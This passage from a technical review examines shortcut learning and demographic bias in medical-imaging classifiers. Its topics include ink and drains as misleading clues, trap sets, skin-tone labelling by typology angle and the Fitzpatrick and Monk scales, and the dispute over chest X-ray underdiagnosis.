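Bissoto, Valle and Avila looked for the clues responsible in a follow-up paper, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020). They labelled every image by hand for dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches on the skin. None had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. The network may be combining many weak clues, but they thought it was more likely using subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. If it is using such differences, curators can't find and remove them by inspecting the images.

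### What cropping, masking and removal lose

When Winkler and colleagues cropped the ink-marked images closely around the lesion, specificity rose to 97.2 per cent, with three false alarms and no missed melanomas. That is better than the result on the unmarked photographs, so the ink may not have been the only misleading thing in the background. However, *Skin Deep Unlearning* notes that cropping is slow and expensive because an experienced dermatologist has to do it to avoid losing important information. Cropping also does not remove misleading clues in the brightness and texture of the remaining pixels.

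Masking removes everything outside the lesion's outline. The 2020 follow-up replaced the background with the average of the training images, and the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the Atlas. The fall is difficult to interpret because accuracy should drop when a network loses a shortcut, but it also drops when the network loses useful information about the skin. Masking also requires an accurate outline, and it doesn't remove the hair, bubbles and rulers that often lie across the lesion itself.

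Removing the marked images can waste a lot of data. In the example with 1,000 lesions, it would discard 60 of the 100 melanomas but only 45 of the 900 moles. The network would also never see ink in training, so its response to an inked lesion in a clinic would be unpredictable. Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping ink out of images intended for a classifier. That would avoid the problem if doctors complied, but *Skin Deep Unlearning* calls changing every dermatologist's habits "highly unrealistic".

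Equalising disease rates between hospitals has a similar drawback. To lower Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate to NIH's while keeping all its other X-rays, developers would have to discard about 14,200 of its 14,515 pneumonia images.

Curators can instead mark where the disease lies on each image to direct the network to it. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) found that such labels on chest X-rays reduced shortcut learning and improved diagnosis, especially on external images. However, someone qualified has to mark the images.

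### Tests that separate the clue from the disease

These remedies are hard to judge with an ordinary test set, because a network that stops using a shortcut may score lower. Bissoto and colleagues therefore built "trap sets", in which artefacts that appeared with malignant lesions in training appear with benign ones in the test. A network that relies on the artefacts then makes systematic mistakes.

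Their smaller network had an AUROC of 0.722 on the Atlas but 0.447 on the trap test, which is worse than chance. A larger network scored 0.526 on the trap test. Masking the background raised the trap-test scores to 0.624 for the smaller network and 0.558 for the larger one, but left most of the problem in place. Training the smaller network to ignore the marks raised its score only to 0.514, although *Skin Deep Unlearning* later reported more success with ink and rulers.

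A trap set deliberately exaggerates the misleading clue, so a model's AUROC on it is a poor measure of accuracy in a clinic. It can also test only the clues that somebody has thought to label. Paired photographs of the same lesion with and without ink avoid the exaggeration, but a doctor has to photograph every lesion twice.

### When a clue is more common in one group

A shortcut can produce a performance gap between patient groups even if the classifier does not use group membership. Suppose doctors ink half the harmless moles in one group and a tenth of those in another. At the specificities reported in the ink study, the classifier would raise false alarms for about 35 per cent of harmless moles in the first group and 20 per cent in the second.

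Olesen and colleagues found that chest drains could be a similarly misleading clue in chest X-rays. Earlier studies had shown that classifiers for pneumothorax (collapsed lung) performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. In the CheXpert dataset, about half of the men and half of the women with a collapsed lung had a visible drain. But among patients without a collapsed lung, drains were visible in 23.0 per cent of men and 14.7 per cent of women. A network that relies on drains as a sign of disease should therefore produce more false alarms for men.

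The difference in AUROC between men and women was statistically significant on the original test set, but not when the researchers made the proportion of drains equal for both sexes. This suggests that drains caused much of the difference, though the patients also differed in their other illnesses, which the study did not explore further. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* also cautions that an apparent gap can come from differences in the groups' diagnoses.

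The same study found a second likely shortcut for diagnosing atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue. Wires from heart monitors appeared in 95 per cent of the sampled healthy images on which the network did worst, but only 10 per cent of those on which it did best. Among diseased images the pattern reversed, with wires in 50 per cent of the worst group and 99 per cent of the best. Olesen and colleagues didn't test whether the wires explain the difference between men and women for that diagnosis.

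If nobody has recorded which images contain drains or wires, comparing results by sex or age can reveal a gap like this but not its cause. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same objection to audits based only on recorded attributes. Automated searches for shortcuts are meant to find the causes such audits miss.

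## Labelling skin tone, from 2019

Olesen and colleagues could compare men with women because the X-ray archives included each patient's sex. Most skin-image archives had no information about skin tone, so nobody could balance them by tone or measure accuracy for darker skin. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (2021), Groh, Harris and colleagues found Fitzpatrick skin types in only one of the public collections they listed, PAD-UFES-20, and only for 579 of its 1,373 patients.

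A doctor can assign a Fitzpatrick type in person, from the patient's history of burning and tanning and the colour of their skin, hair and eyes. If the clinic didn't record the type of a patient whose images are already in an archive, either people judge the skin in the photograph or a program calculates its colour.

### Computing skin tone from pixels

The usual calculation is the individual typology angle. A program converts the pixels of healthy skin to a colour system in which L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The angle in degrees is

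angle = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

For skin with L* = 70 and b* = 15, the individual typology angle is the arctangent of (70 − 50)/15, or about 53°. Larger angles mean lighter skin. *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets* (Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues, 2019) applied the angle to skin-image collections, and *Detecting Melanoma Fairly* (Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2022) used cut-offs to convert it to Fitzpatrick types.

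| Angle | Skin tone category | Fitzpatrick type |
|---|---|---|
| Above 55° | Very light | I |
| 41° to 55° | Light | II |
| 28° to 41° | Intermediate | III |
| 19° to 28° | Tanned | IV |
| 10° to 19° | Tanned | V |
| 10° or less | Dark | VI |

Lighting can easily change the result. If a darker photograph of the same skin lowers L* from 70 to 55 and leaves b* at 15, the angle falls from 53° to 18°, and the patient's label changes from type II to type V. The bottom category is also broad. *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021) shows seven face photographs with angles from −40° to −85°, all of which count as "dark". That range is as wide as types II to V combined.

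Kinyanjui and colleagues estimated the angle for HAM10000 and for SD-198, a collection of 6,548 clinical images. They trained a network to separate healthy skin from the lesion. Angles calculated from its outlines differed from those calculated from correct outlines by an average of 0.4° for dermoscopic images and 3.6° for clinical ones. These differences reflect the accuracy of the outlining, not whether the photographs show the skin's true colour. The researchers also excluded about a third of the clinical images, including some conditions of the palms and soles, where skin tone is hard to judge. This could matter because most melanomas in darker skin are acral.

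Most images in both collections had angles between 34.5° and 48°, so darker skin was scarce. The team trained a classifier on each collection and compared its accuracy across eight bands of skin tone. *Fairness of Classifiers Across Skin Tones in Dermatology* (2020) reports that accuracy did not change with the angle on the dermoscopic images, but fell by 0.002 per degree on the clinical images (95 per cent confidence interval 0.001 to 0.003). Larger angles mean lighter skin, so the clinical classifier was slightly more accurate on darker skin, by about two percentage points for every 10 degrees.

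Kinyanjui and colleagues saw no particular trend in either result and asked for more comprehensive data. Accuracy was not measurably lower for the scarcer skin tones. This is weak evidence against Adamson and Smith's warning, because there were few dark-skinned patients to test and accuracy over all diagnoses can stay the same while sensitivity to melanoma falls.

### Experts, crowds and the algorithm

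*Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of labelling skin tone on 320 textbook photographs of skin conditions. Three dermatologists assigned a Fitzpatrick type to each image, as did crowds of workers at two labelling companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, and an algorithm based on the typology angle.

| Compared with a dermatologist | Same type | Within one type |
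|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% |
| Scale AI's crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% |
| Centaur Labs' crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% |
| Typology-angle algorithm | 27–40% | 69–76% |

The crowds' labels correlated with the dermatologists' about as well as the dermatologists' correlated with each other (0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.84 to 0.86). The algorithm's labels correlated with the dermatologists' at only 0.52 to 0.57, even though Groh and colleagues had tuned its cut-offs to match the dermatologists' labels. One problem was that the filter meant to select skin pixels often kept white underwear in photographs of dark-skinned people.

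The crowd's correlation with one dermatologist rose from 0.74 with three labels per image to 0.84 with twelve, then levelled off near 0.88 with more labels. Crowds did worse on difficult images. In Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of 16,577 clinical images, the two companies' labels differed by more than one type on about 9 per cent of images. On a sample of these, even the dermatologists' correlation with each other fell to between 0.59 and 0.66, and the algorithm's correlation with them was close to zero. Groh and colleagues recommend using crowds for most images and sending the disputed ones to experts. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026), which uses the same collection, repeats part of its analysis with the second company's labels as another precaution.

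Two raters who agree to within one type can still put the same patient in different groups. One dermatologist labelled 78 of the textbook images type V or VI, while another labelled 57 that way. The second dermatologist labelled 23 of the first one's 78 images type III or IV. Two researchers who each relied on a different one of these dermatologists would therefore measure accuracy on noticeably different sets of "darker" patients.

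None of these annotators had seen the patients. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (Weir, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared photograph labels with the skin types that dermatologists had assigned in person to 64 patients. Crowd annotators looking at dermoscopic images chose the same type as the dermatologists 55.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest for type VI (79.6 per cent) and lowest for type IV (36.1 per cent).

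### One set of predictions, three fairness findings

*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) compares published ways of computing the typology angle on HAM10000. All use the same formula and cut-offs but choose the skin pixels differently. Kinyanjui's method outlines the healthy skin and takes a typical colour from it. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's method samples eight small patches near the edges and keeps the lightest, on the assumption that lesions are darker than the skin around them.

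The two methods agreed poorly, especially about dark skin. The outlining method labelled as type II most of the images that the patch method labelled type VI. Much of the disagreement came from how the angle was calculated. Some images have a bluish cast, which makes b* negative. With L* = 70 and b* = −5, the ordinary arctangent gives −76°, or type VI, although the skin is as light as in the first example. A version of the function that takes the signs into account gives 104°, or type I. Switching to that version moved about 22 per cent of all images to type I. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei had noticed implausibly many type VI images in their ISIC data and suspected dark lighting, but the arctangent error may explain many of them.

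Kalb and colleagues then trained one classifier and grouped its predictions by the skin types each method assigned. They measured balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across the seven diagnoses. With the outlining method, balanced accuracy declined from type I to type IV. With the original patch method, it was lowest for the lightest and darkest skin. With the corrected patch method, it was lowest for the lightest skin and tended to rise as skin got darker. Depending on the labelling method, a researcher could have reported bias against darker skin, both extremes or lighter skin from the same predictions.

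The outlining method and the corrected patch method agreed on a label of type IV or darker for only eight images. A dermatologist who looked at them thought they were probably dark photographs of type III or lighter skin. HAM10000 may therefore contain no patients of types IV to VI, in which case Morales-Forero and colleagues' estimate of one darker-skinned image for every 20 lighter ones is much too high. Kinyanjui's flat result on the same images would then not apply to darker skin.

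The formula works well when a device controls the light. Weir and colleagues measured skin with a colorimeter, which shines its own light on the skin, and repeated readings of the angle agreed closely (0.98, where 1 is perfect). Angles computed from dermoscopic images of the same patients barely agreed with the colorimeter (0.00 to 0.19). Standardised photography can help. In the 2021 face-recognition study, which used mugshot-style pictures, automated labels matched the human consensus about as well as two people matched each other. Most medical archives mix cameras and lighting, and nobody can go back and measure the patients' skin.

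### The Fitzpatrick scale and the Monk scale

Human labels have a different weakness, the scale itself. In the 1988 version of the Fitzpatrick scale that Groh and colleagues reproduce, types I to IV are all "white", type V is "brown" and type VI is "black". Most of the world's variation in darker skin has to fit into two or three steps. The scale classifies skin by how it reacts to sun, so a person's type stays the same when a tan changes their skin tone. When Weir and colleagues compared labels with colorimeter readings, the Fitzpatrick types overlapped more than the categories of two other scales, particularly from type IV to type VI.

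Defenders of the scale mostly argue that it is usable rather than right. Groh and colleagues call it an imperfect starting point. It correlates strongly with measured melanin, dermatologists already use it, and it allows finer comparisons than race alone.

The main alternative is the Monk scale, ten colour swatches that the sociologist Ellis Monk developed with Google to cover darker skin more evenly. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), which Monk co-authored, tested the scale on 1,515 photographs of 19 people. Annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana labelled every photograph. Their median label was within one step of Monk's own for all but one person, and did about as well in poor light as in good light.

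Labels varied by region. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India tended to place one person at steps 3 to 5, while photographers in the United States chose 5 to 7. When image quality is poor or unknown, Schumann and colleagues therefore recommend ten annotators per image, over three times the usual number, with two from each of five regions. Their photographs showed people in ordinary poses, which give an annotator much more information than a close-up of a mole.

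Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, found no advantage for the Monk scale over the Fitzpatrick scale when three annotators rated the faces of 90 hospital patients. Agreement was 0.64 for Monk and 0.66 for Fitzpatrick, but both confidence intervals ran from 0.02 to above 0.8, so the study could not have detected a moderate difference between the scales. Annotators also rated patients closer to the middle of each scale than the patients rated themselves. Some of this gap could come from random error in the patients' self-ratings, which they made without a mirror.

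Weir and colleagues' results favour the Monk scale somewhat. Two raters who saw the patients in person agreed well (0.75), and the Monk steps matched measured colour better than Fitzpatrick types did, though still weakly. Weir and colleagues also ran a melanoma classifier on harmless lesions. Its scores differed more clearly by Monk step than by Fitzpatrick type, with higher risk scores at steps 8 and 9. The scale still lacks public documentation of how Monk chose and spaced the shades. More steps also mean fewer exact matches between annotators. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators chose the same Monk step for 38.8 per cent of images and came within one step for 88 per cent.

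### How finely to divide a collection

Researchers often merge the six Fitzpatrick types into three pairs, partly because they have so few images of darker skin. In *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (September 2025), Shah, Sankhe and colleagues tested the effect of even coarser groups. They trained classifiers on 165 clinical images each time to separate malignant from benign lesions, and tested them on 50 images from each pair of types. The figures are average AUROCs over 20 runs.

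| Training images | Tested on I–II | Tested on III–IV | Tested on V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced across all three pairs | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| I–II only | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| III–IV only | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| V–VI only | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| I–IV merged | 0.84 | 0.86 | not reported |

Merging the two lighter groups lowered the AUROC on types I and II from 0.87 to 0.84, which was statistically significant, but the drop on types III and IV was not. Shah and colleagues conclude that coarse labels can harm performance and suggest moving to another scale. But they kept the training set at 165 images, so the merged set held fewer images of each group. The classifier may have done worse because it had fewer closely matching examples, which would not happen if a curator merged the labels and kept all the images.

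The experiment also didn't test a finer division of darker skin tones, the change that critics of the Fitzpatrick scale most want. The two source collections supplied only 216 usable images of types V and VI, of which 166 were left for training after the test images were set aside. Splitting them would have produced two very small groups with unreliable labels. One of Groh's dermatologists labelled 30 textbook images as type VI, and another labelled 17 of those as type V.

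It makes sense to record the finest labels available and choose the groups for each analysis, because a curator can merge fine labels later but can't split coarse ones. *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025) found that fairness measures on two collections changed with how it divided skin colour into categories. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) avoids categories and uses the typology angle as a continuous number, since a group average can hide differences within the group. This removes the arbitrary boundaries, but lighting still causes errors in the angle.

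### How a wrong label hides or creates a gap

Suppose a test set has 400 melanomas on lighter skin and 20 on darker skin, and a classifier's sensitivity is 0.9 on lighter skin and 0.6 on darker skin. If 5 per cent of the tone labels in each group are wrong, the group labelled darker contains 20 lighter-skinned patients and 19 darker-skinned ones. Its measured sensitivity is then 0.75, and the measured gap between the groups shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.15. The smaller group's result is distorted more because even a low error rate in the larger group adds many mislabelled patients relative to the smaller group's size.

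Wrong labels can also create a false gap between skin tones. Suppose all 420 patients have lighter skin, but 20 of the photographs are badly underexposed, and the classifier finds 90 per cent of the melanomas in the well-exposed photographs and 60 per cent in the underexposed ones. If a typology-angle program labels the underexposed photographs as dark skin, the results will show a gap of 30 percentage points between skin tones. Developers might then collect more images of darker skin when the immediate fault was the exposure.

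## Evidence and dispute from chest X-rays, pathology and eye images, from 2020

Chest X-ray archives record each patient's sex, and sometimes age and race, so researchers could train the same network on different mixes of patients and measure its accuracy on each group.

### Men and women in the training set

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 diseases in the NIH chest X-rays. They varied the share of women in the training set from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25, and repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data. Each disease had the same number of images from men as from women, so a difference in disease rates could not produce a gap in performance between the sexes.

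Networks trained only on men had a lower AUROC on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse was true for men. Even when one sex supplied a quarter of the training images, its average AUROC across the diseases was significantly lower than after balanced training. The pattern was the same with two other network designs and in the CheXpert collection. This is good evidence that representation bias alone lowers accuracy, because only the mix of patients changed.

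A network trained on a balanced set performed about as well on each sex as one trained only on that sex. The balanced set had half as many images of women as the all-female set, so the images of men seem to have made up for the missing images of women. That makes sense if most signs of disease are the same in both sexes and the network needs some examples from each to handle differences in anatomy.

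A similar experiment on brain scans had a different result. Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, trained a convolutional network to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using 379 people at a time. As the share of women in the training data rose, the network tended to improve for both sexes. The trends were statistically significant only in a harder test, in which the network had to predict which patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within five years. Petersen and colleagues suggest that women may be diagnosed at an earlier stage of brain damage, which could make their scans more useful for training, but didn't test this.

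The researchers also fitted a much simpler model, a formula that combined age with three brain volumes. It was more accurate than the network, and its accuracy did not depend measurably on the mix of men and women in the training set. The researchers had chosen its inputs from medical knowledge, so the model was less able to fit the particular people in that set.

Imbalanced training data doesn't explain every accuracy gap in chest X-rays either. On the NIH images, networks trained only on women still detected a collapsed lung less accurately in women than in men. One suspected cause was breast tissue, which casts a shadow over the lower lungs. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that this shadow also makes the area harder for radiologists to read.

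Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether anatomy explains the gap in accuracy between the sexes by cropping off the lower two-fifths of every image. Accuracy fell slightly for both sexes, but the gap remained. On CheXpert, results for collapsed lung were instead better for women, which is hard to explain by anatomy. They then trained on one collection and tested on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, regardless of which collection was used for training.

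So something about the NIH test images or their labels probably causes most of that gap. Chest drains are one possible cause, as Olesen and colleagues later showed on CheXpert, and wrong labels are another. The program that labelled the NIH images from radiologists' reports could label a patient healthy because of the phrase "no change from previous", and some patients had well over 100 X-rays. Test accuracy was considerably higher when Weng and colleagues kept one X-ray per patient, preferring those with a disease label, than when they chose each patient's X-ray at random. They took this as evidence that many of the "healthy" labels are wrong.

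### Missed disease in under-served patients

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, measured missed disease directly on CheXpert, the NIH collection, MIMIC-CXR (from a Boston hospital) and all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. They used the label "no finding", which means that an X-ray shows none of the listed diseases. For a group s, the underdiagnosis rate is

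P(Ŷ = 1 | s, Y = 0)

where Y is the recorded label, Ŷ is the classifier's output, and 1 stands for "no finding". In other words, it is the share of the group's diseased X-rays that the classifier calls healthy.

The classifier trained on MIMIC-CXR, using one threshold for everybody, missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. The results by race and insurance cover only patients who had been in intensive care, because the hospital collected those details only for them.

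Classifiers also missed disease more often in women and younger patients in CheXpert, but in the NIH collection they missed it most often in men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the NIH test set had only 37 "no finding" X-rays from patients over 80, and that the NIH hospital admits only people whose illnesses it is studying.

The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. Random errors would have increased both, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the classifier was selectively labelling these patients as healthy. Doctors miss some diseases more often in the same groups, and the team suspected that the classifier had learned this pattern from them and made it worse.

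Another measure, the share of patients called healthy who were actually ill, gave the opposite ranking, with lower rates for women and younger patients. Both results can be true. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young patients and 800 of 1,000 old patients are ill, and that the classifier misses 30 per cent of the ill young patients and 15 per cent of the ill old ones. If it correctly identifies 80 per cent of healthy patients in each group, then about 9 per cent of the young patients it calls healthy are ill, compared with about 43 per cent of the old ones.

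### The dispute over the missed-disease pattern

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the experiment could not show what caused the pattern. Their first objection was that the groups differed in age and health. In CheXpert, 7 to 9 per cent of X-rays from women over 40 had the "no finding" label, depending on race. For women under 40 the figure was 14 to 21 per cent, and highest for Black women. When disease is rarer in one group, a classifier that uses the same threshold for every group tends to miss more of that group's disease and raise fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this pattern, which can arise even if every label is correct. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also objected that such differences need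 to be taken into account.

The second objection was that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each archive at random, so any disease that doctors had missed would be mislabelled in both the training and test sets. A network would then look perfect if it copied the doctors, and any disease it found that they had missed would count as a false alarm. The labels were also unreliable in general. On a sample of CheXpert, the labelling program's "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.76 against radiologists' labels.

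Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found fewer false alarms in under-served groups, which doesn't fit the second scenario very well. A fair network tested against labels with doctors' omissions should seem to raise more false alarms in those groups. The likelier explanations are that disease rates differed or that the network had partly learned the omissions, but the original experiment can't distinguish between them.

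Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the classifiers were fair, but wanted to know what caused the disparities because the remedy depends on the cause. Developers can correct for different ages and disease rates by resampling, reweighting or changing thresholds, but wrong labels require new labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had argued that unequal rates of missed disease harm patients even when the disease is rarer in their group. They were also wary of separate thresholds for different groups, because small groups give unreliable estimates and people do not always describe their race consistently.

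Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested the first objection in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained classifiers on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, then resampled the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and disease rates.

| | White patients, original test | Black patients, original test | White patients, matched test | Black patients, matched test |
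|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed disease, CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Missed disease, MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Effusions found, CheXpert | 77% | 71% | 78% | 72% |
| Effusions found, MIMIC-CXR | 84% | 79% | 85% | 80% |

Matching removed the gap in missed disease on CheXpert and most of it on MIMIC-CXR, so Bernhardt and colleagues seem largely right about that measure. A hospital with the original mix of patients would still see the gap. Knowing that age and disease rates cause it would only help the hospital decide what to adjust.

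Matching hardly changed the gap for pleural effusion. On CheXpert, the AUROC was also lower for Black patients (0.85 against 0.87 after matching), so the classifier was slightly worse at ranking their X-rays. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was slightly higher for Black patients, which suggests a problem with the shared threshold. Glocker and colleagues could not identify the cause, and matching cannot correct wrong labels.

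### Recognising race from an image

Radiologists generally assumed that an X-ray does not reveal a patient's race. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On outside data, the AUROC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers tested ordinary explanations for the network's ability to predict race, and none accounted for it. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached only 0.65. The network could still predict race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, so it was not just recognising the hospital. It could also do so after the researchers removed information about bone density, and it still did better than chance on images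 shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. The information is spread so widely that one-ninth of the X-ray was usually almost as good as the whole, so a curator can't crop it out.

Race is harder to recognise in some kinds of scan than in others. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but they were much worse at predicting race and did not generalise well to other institutions. To predict race, they seemed to rely on other characteristics that are more common in some racial groups than in others.

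A network that can recognise race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues tested for this by taking a network trained to detect disease, replacing its last layer with one trained to predict race, and keeping the other layers frozen. The new layer could predict race, which suggested that the network had learned about race while learning about disease.

Glocker and colleagues repeated the test with controls. The AUROC for identifying Black patients was 0.78 with a disease network trained on all patients and 0.79 with one trained only on White patients. It was also 0.78 with a network trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 with one whose weights were random. A network that has never been trained on X-rays can't have learned to use race in diagnosis, so passing this test is weak evidence that a network does so.

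Glocker and colleagues then trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. The disease results stayed about the same, though they might have changed if race had been useful for detecting disease. The researchers also examined the embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent each image, and found that the differences that best separated racial groups were mostly unrelated to those that separated sick from healthy patients. They found no strong evidence that the disease classifier used race. But its effusion scores were distributed differently for Black patients, and they warned that their methods could miss weak connections.

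### Disease frequency, appearance and labelling

*No Fair Lunch*, whose final version appeared in 2024, classifies dataset bias by how group membership becomes linked to the diagnosis. Groups can differ in how often the disease appears in the data, what it looks like, or how people label it, and each kind of difference needs a different fix.

Training data can misstate how often a disease occurs in a group. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 skin lesions are cancer in each of two groups, but 60 of the second group's 100 cancer patients never reach a clinic. The archive then has 40 cancers among 940 lesions for that group, or about 4 per cent instead of 10. Those 40 are correctly labelled and look as they should, so developers can count each one two and a half times or collect more. This works if the missing cancers resemble those in the archive. If a disease really is more common in one group,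 as Alzheimer's disease is in older people, the classifier should keep using that difference.

Bias is harder to correct when it affects how a disease looks in the images. Suppose one region sends patients for an ultrasound scan when a lump is 1 centimetre wide, while another waits until it is 3 centimetres. If the regions also use different scanners, a network can learn to associate the second region's scans with large tumours only. It may then miss small tumours if that region starts scanning patients earlier. Giving the existing scans more weight in training would not help, because none of them show small tumours from that region, so someone would have to collect new scans that do.

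Sometimes the difference in appearance is biological. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. In such cases the network should learn the signs for each group, and may need the patient's sex as an input.

A program that labels X-rays by reading radiologists' reports might recognise disease in 95 of 100 sick patients with English reports but only 70 of 100 with Spanish ones. The other 30 patients with Spanish reports would then have their X-rays labelled "healthy". Showing that group's images twice as often in training would not lower the error rate, because 60 of 200 labels would be wrong, which is still 30 per cent. Fixing the problem requires relabelling all the images to the same standard.

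Jones and Glocker tested the effect of label errors by relabelling a quarter of the diseased patients in one group as "healthy". They did this for 11 combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, then tested the networks trained on the changed labels against the original ones. They also measured how well a network could identify the groups from the images.

| Groups | Images | AUROC for identifying the group |
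|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Eye photographs | 0.64 |
| Fitzpatrick types I–III and IV–VI | Clinical images of skin | 0.89 |
| White and non-white patients | Chest X-rays | 0.94–0.95 |
| Men and women | Chest X-rays | 0.98–0.99 |

Where this AUROC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as the groups became easier to identify, and the other group was mostly unaffected. Gichoya and colleagues' finding matters partly because a network that can recognise race from an X-ray can learn to miss more disease in Black patients if doctors do.

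Developers cannot tell from an archive alone which kind of bias it has, so *No Fair Lunch* recommends that they state which kind they are assuming before they choose how to correct it.

### Pathology slides and eye images

In 2024, *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models*, by Vaidya, Chen and colleagues, also reported unequal errors across demographic groups, in programs that diagnose disease from images of tissue slides. According to Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models*, foundation models reduced this bias.

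Harvard Medical School later described a study in which several major pathology foundation models diagnosed cancer with unequal accuracy across patients' self-reported race, gender and age. The study's senior author, Kun-Hsing Yu, was surprised because pathologists consider it a "mission impossible" to read a patient's demographics from a slide. His team's method, FAIR-Path, helped reduce the gaps in accuracy.

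For eye images, *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) examined a classifier for primary open-angle glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Its missed and false diagnoses affected women and people under 60 the most. If a group has more errors of both kinds, changing the diagnostic threshold can reduce one kind only by increasing the other. The paper describes its findings as likely to apply elsewhere, but it used only one dataset, so the evidence for that is weak.

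### Foundation models and combined groups

X-ray foundation models learn from far more images than the classifiers of 2020 did, but they have shown the same kinds of performance gap between patient groups. Glocker's group examined one in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2022). *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a review from June 2026, reports the group's CheXpert results at a threshold with a 20 per cent false-positive rate. Compared with the average across patient groups, performance on "no finding" was 6.8 to 7.8 per cent lower for women, and performance on pleural effusion was 10.7 to 11.6 per cent lower for Black patients. These figures are relative falls in sensitivity plus specificity minus one, not percentages of patients missed.

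*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Yang, 2024) compared board-certified radiologists with foundation models that learn from images and text. The models missed more disease in marginalised groups than the radiologists did, and the models' miss rates were higher still in combined groups such as Black women. The comparison helps check whether the models missed disease because the X-rays were hard to read, since such X-rays should be hard for radiologists too.

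In the 2025 journal version, the rate of missed disease on MIMIC-CXR differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease again had fewer false alarms. Disease rates vary a lot with age, so Bernhardt and colleagues' first objection applies to this gap too, and the size of the gap doesn't show how much of it comes from the model.

Researchers also define these gaps in different ways. In an October 2026 review, Alluhaibi found published sensitivity gaps of 0.062 to 0.281 by sex, age and race on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. He compared the definitions in five studies and judged them too different to combine into one estimate. A gap measured at one hospital may also change at another, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

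A study can avoid differences between patients by keeping each case the same and changing only the description of the patient. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (June 2026) did this with 286 radiology cases and three general-purpose models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). Each case had eight versions, covering four racial or ethnic groups and both sexes.

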